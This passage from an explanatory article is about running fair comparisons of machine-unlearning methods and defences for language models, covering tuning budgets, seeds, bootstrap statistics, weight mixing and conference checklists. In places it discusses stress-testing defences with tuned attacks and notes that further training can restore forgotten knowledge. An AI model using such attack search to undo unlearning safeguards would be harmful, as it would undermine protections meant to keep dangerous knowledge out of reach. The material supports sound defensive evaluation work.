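This is straightforward for utility but less so for forgetting. Dorna and colleagues argue that researchers may tune on the forget set, because a developer knows exactly what the model has to forget and can keep checking until the model has forgotten it. That is reasonable, but the developer doesn't know how users will phrase their questions, so the final test can use new wording for the same facts. Shkabrii and colleagues did this in a benchmark about fictitious people. They trained the models on four phrasings of each question and tested them on two others.

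The utility test should also exclude questions that appear in the retain data used for training. NPO and another method scored higher for utility on TOFU than the original model did, because they had trained on retain-set answers that are also in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues counted any utility above the original model's as 100 per cent when they calculated the areas. This removes the apparent gain, but training on the test answers could still hide damage to the model's other knowledge.

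## What should a fair comparison do and report?

Researchers can favour a method without meaning to if they choose the search space, the selection rule or the number of seeds after seeing some results. A fair comparison settles these choices first:

1. State the claim. Say whether it concerns a method in general, a method with its published settings or a released checkpoint, and name the models, data and attacks it covers.
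2. Run each baseline in its original setting with several seeds, and check whether the published result returns.
3. Write down each method's search space, number of trials and selection rule, and publish them with a date before the first trial. Make the published settings one of the trials.
4. Search separately for every method, including the new one.
5. Choose one configuration per method by the declared rule.
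6. Retrain it with fresh seeds, and test it on questions that the search didn't use. If the method is a defence, tune the attack against it.
7. Report all the results, including the failures.

Step 4 is the hardest to do fairly, because the designers of a new method can't undo the trials they ran while developing it. But they can run the final comparison on data they didn't use during development. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) takes a similar precaution by tuning every method on one random subset of the training data and then measuring forgetting on other subsets of the same size.

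The rule in step 5 should depend on the purpose of the unlearning. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) expresses the rule as a score S and chooses the configuration in the grid with the lowest S. The original model, validation data and forget set stay fixed throughout the search. The paper defines one score for privacy and another for removing bias, so the best configuration in the same grid can differ between the two purposes.

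### When a reproduction fails

If a baseline doesn't reproduce its published result in step 2, the testers should first check whether the published number lies within the range of results from their own seeds. If it doesn't, they should send the designers their code and logs, which can help both sides. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues found the fault in TAR's data shuffling only after another team's results led them to look.

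The testers can also evaluate the released checkpoint, if there is one. If its score matches the published one, the evaluation is probably sound and the problem is in the training. If it doesn't, retraining won't help until someone has explained the difference in evaluation.

If nobody can find out why a reproduced result differs from the published one, the testers should report both numbers, for example "published 0.15; reproduced 0.31, range 0.24 to 0.38 over five seeds; designers consulted". Reporting only the reproduced number could make a new method look better than it is, and leaving the baseline out would hide a failure that other researchers need to know about.

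### What to report

| Entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Grid or range for each hyperparameter | A good value may lie outside it |
| Trials run and trials failed | They show the real tuning budget and how often a developer could expect a collapse |
| Chosen values, and whether each is at an edge | A value at an edge suggests that the range was too narrow |
| Selection rule, with any exceptions | Another rule might pick another winner |
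| Result with published settings, beside the searched result | The difference shows how much the search gained |
| Seeds, with the score of every run | Readers can calculate their own intervals and worst cases |
| Code version, software and hardware | Each can change a result even when the seed is the same |
| Computing time per trial and in total | Equal numbers of trials can have very unequal costs |

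Some recent papers already publish much of this. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) lists each baseline's hyperparameter grid and the number of candidates in it, such as 12 for fine-tuning and 36 for a method called Bad Teacher. It also reports the value that the search selected most often for each hyperparameter, and in how many of 18 runs. A value selected in nearly every run probably transfers well, while widely varying selections suggest that the hyperparameter needs tuning in each new case.

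A published hyperparameter grid also lets readers notice when baselines were tuned unequally. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes its baselines as "carefully tuned" and lists the values tried for each. Those values make 144 combinations for a baseline called GA+ and 36 for ℓ1-sparse, which pushes many weights to zero. All 36 use the same learning rate, 0.01.

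Papers should report search ranges beside the chosen values, because readers can then notice problems that the final scores don't reveal. The tables from Yüce and colleagues contain two possible examples. In their first search, RMU's best learning rate was 0.0000488, just under the limit of 0.00005. In a second search, on a larger model, the limit was five times the first chosen rate, and the best rate was 0.000221. The first limit may have been too low, although the change of model could also explain the increase. The tables also give a range of 0.1 to 5 for the forget-loss weights, but the chosen value for ETW, which weights tokens by the model's uncertainty, is 0.033, which appears to be a mistake.

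A fair comparison should report its software and hardware because both can change the results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) saw results change with the model of graphics processor and the version of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. One of their five training pipelines was never perfectly reproducible, even with every seed fixed.

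### How many seeds are enough?

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness affects a score in image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and an immunology prediction problem. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each. How the data was split into training and test sets had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the data order caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights, as did repeating the whole hyperparameter search, on average.

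None of the tasks was unlearning, so the proportions may differ for unlearning. The nearest equivalent of resampling the data there is changing the forget set, since some facts are harder to remove than others. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* combines three original models, three forget sets and three repeats, for 27 runs per method. This is more informative than 27 seeds on one forget set, although the runs aren't fully independent because they share models and forget sets.

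Retraining the chosen configuration doesn't show what another search would have found. If V is the variance of one run, and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a search, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 0.36V with five runs and 0.21V with a hundred, and more runs can't bring it below 0.2V. To get below that, researchers have to repeat the search. For T trials per search and k final results, this takes about k × T runs instead of k + T. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 results took 1,070 hours with repeated searches and 21 hours with a single search. They recommend the single search for teams with small budgets, provided everything else varies between the final runs.

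To decide whether method A is better than method B, they estimate P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher in one run of each. They call a difference meaningful at about 0.75, a threshold they based on improvements published in machine learning. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations. They calculate the number of runs per method from

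N ≥ [(1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5))]² ≈ 28.9

so they need 29. Each 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and allows a 5 per cent error rate, one for false alarms and one for missed improvements.

Few teams can run each method 29 times, but detecting a larger gap takes fewer runs. Under the same assumptions, five runs per method give a standard t-test about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of two standard deviations. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, five seeds are usually enough to detect a lead of 0.04 but not one of 0.02.

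Running methods A and B in pairs that share a seed and forget set, with a new seed and forget set for each pair, can measure the difference between them more precisely. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 0.042 to 0.03, so half as many runs give the same precision. Pairing doesn't help if the seeds and forget sets that suit A are no more likely than others to suit B.

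Suppose A wins 22 of 29 pairs, so the estimate of P(A > B) is 22/29, or 0.76. A bootstrap gives a confidence interval:

1. Draw 29 pairs at random from the original 29, returning each pair before the next draw.
2. Record the share that A wins.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the shares.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent.

The remaining shares range from 17/29 to 26/29, so the 95 per cent interval is 0.59 to 0.90. A is better under Bouthillier and colleagues' proposed rule, which requires the lower end to be above 0.5 and the upper end to be above 0.75.

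The rule is fairly generous, because an upper end above 0.75 means only that the data haven't ruled out a meaningful advantage. A would also pass with 20 wins, which puts the lower end of the interval at 0.52. The rule can still miss real improvements, since a method with a true probability of 0.75 wins at least 20 of 29 pairs only about 83 per cent of the time. The figure of 29 comes from a test that compares all the scores with one another, and counting wins within pairs uses less of that information.

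This bootstrap doesn't work with five pairs. If A wins all five, every resample also has five wins, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. But if the two methods were equally good, A would still win all five about once in 32 comparisons. It is better to calculate a 95% interval for the average difference by taking the mean of the five differences plus or minus 2.78 × s/√5, where s is their standard deviation.

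Comparing many methods increases the number of false alarms. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, testing every pair at a 5 per cent error rate would still produce an average of 1.4 false alarms. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold in such cases.

### Can researchers afford this?

The usual objection to separate searches is that they cost too much. With eight methods, 40 configurations per method and three seeds per configuration, a comparison takes

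8 × 40 × 3 = 960 runs

A cheaper plan uses one seed in the search and then reruns each method's three best configurations with five fresh seeds:

8 × 40 + 8 × 3 × 5 = 440 runs

The 440-run plan needs 54 per cent fewer runs than the 960-run plan and often loses little. If the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the seed adds noise of the same size, the configuration chosen with 960 runs is truly about 0.037 better than the average one, and the one chosen with 440 runs is about 0.036 better. The 440-run plan also gives a more accurate score. The 960-run plan reports the same three runs used to choose the winner, which overstates its score by about 0.012, while the five reruns in the 440-run plan overstate it by about 0.004. Scoring each winner on another five runs would remove the remaining overstatement and bring the total to 480 runs.

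A search that tries each configuration on only one seed can reject a good one by chance. If a configuration works on four seeds out of five, the search has a one-in-five chance of missing it. This puts methods whose results vary more between seeds at a greater disadvantage.

For defences, a lucky seed may be the bigger danger. If a configuration fails under 40 per cent of data orders, testing three orders instead of one cuts the chance of missing this from 60 to 22 per cent. The top three configurations could therefore still all be fragile. The five reruns would probably expose them, but the researchers would then have no robust configuration to choose. They can declare in advance that they will move on to the next three configurations if this happens.

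Testing defences also requires a search over attack configurations. Trying 40 configurations on one finished model per method adds 320 runs for each type of attack. Doing the same for all 440 trained models would take 17,600 runs. It makes sense to use an attack that needs less compute during the search and run the full attack only on the models selected, as Hossain and colleagues did for Booster and TAR-V.

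Yüce and colleagues tuned each method in 50 trials on a small TOFU model, then moved the settings to an 8-billion-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate, in five trials. This takes far less compute than running all 55 trials on the large model, but it assumes that the best loss weights are the same for both sizes.

### Mixing models instead of tuning them

In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing most of the hyperparameter search with mixtures of model weights. Training a small Llama model with gradient difference took 10.5 minutes, and measuring its extraction strength took about three seconds, so they could test many mixtures in the time it takes to train one more model.

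Their main method, EfficientSoup, needs the original model and two unlearned ones. By default, the two unlearned models use the published settings and differ only in their seeds. The method has two stages:

1. Mix the original model with the better unlearned model, and use a binary search to find the best proportion.
2. Mix the result with the other unlearned model in the same way.

Yang and colleagues compared EfficientSoup with seven tuning runs for each of seven unlearning methods on TOFU. EfficientSoup cut computing time by about 70 per cent and gave a better combined score for forgetting and retention in every case. For NPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 8.4 to 2.5 hours.

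Most of the speed-up comes from training two models instead of seven, which would by itself be 3.5 times faster. The reported figure of 3.3 times therefore depends on comparing against seven runs. Seven runs is also a small search, so beating it doesn't show that mixing would beat the best of 40 configurations.

Mixing can also change the ranking. On Llama-3.2-3B, gradient difference came last of the seven methods after tuning, with a score of 5.64, barely above the untouched model's 5.57. After mixing, it scored 7.78 and came fourth. The leading method, BS-T, rose only from 8.39 to 8.45. A team could create a lead by mixing its own method's weights but only tuning the baselines, so a fair comparison should apply mixing to every method or to none.

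EfficientSoup looks like a good choice for a developer who wants one usable model. It is less useful for ranking methods because, as with the mixing by Wang and colleagues, some methods may withstand dilution better than others. The mixed models withstood adversarial prompts and questions in other languages about as well as tuned ones, but mixing sometimes made it easier to restore the forgotten knowledge through further training. Anyone using EfficientSoup for a safeguard would have to repeat the attack search on the mixed model.

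### Do checklists help?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. For the Evaluations and Datasets track, which suits papers that mainly compare methods, all required materials are due by the paper deadline.

The checklist makes omissions visible but doesn't prevent them. Its instructions, reproduced in *paper information checklist*, let authors answer "no" with a proper justification. One example they give is that error bars would take too much computing. This exemption is reasonable for a single huge training run, but in a comparison of methods it could excuse authors from showing that their lead is larger than the noise. Reviewers can still object, since NeurIPS asks them in its guidelines whether the evidence supports the claims.

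Some conferences also offer artifact review, in which reviewers run the submitted code. This can catch missing files and results that don't reproduce, but it wouldn't have caught the fixed data order in RepNoise's tests. Reviewers also can't tell from working code how many configurations the authors tried for their own method.

Researchers also need a way to publish failed reproductions. The 2026 handbook has a contribution type for negative results, but the standard is high, so simply reporting that one baseline didn't reproduce may not be enough.

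Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, examined 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024 at leading venues. Only 28 had released code, and 12 of those included full instructions covering the software setup, the commands to run and how to adjust the hyperparameters. Complete instructions for rerunning a method as a baseline were therefore available for about a quarter of the papers.

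Li and colleagues didn't count how many papers tuned their baselines or reported how they did it. Chew and colleagues come closer with their classification of eight multimodal benchmarks, but it doesn't cover papers that propose methods. To find this out for unlearning and defence papers, an audit would have to record, for each baseline, the number of trials, the search space and whether the new method got the same tuning budget.

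Conferences could make such an audit easy by asking authors to report how many configurations they tried for each method and its score with the published settings. Reviewers could read both figures in a minute, and authors would need to explain a table with 200 trials for the new method and one for each baseline.
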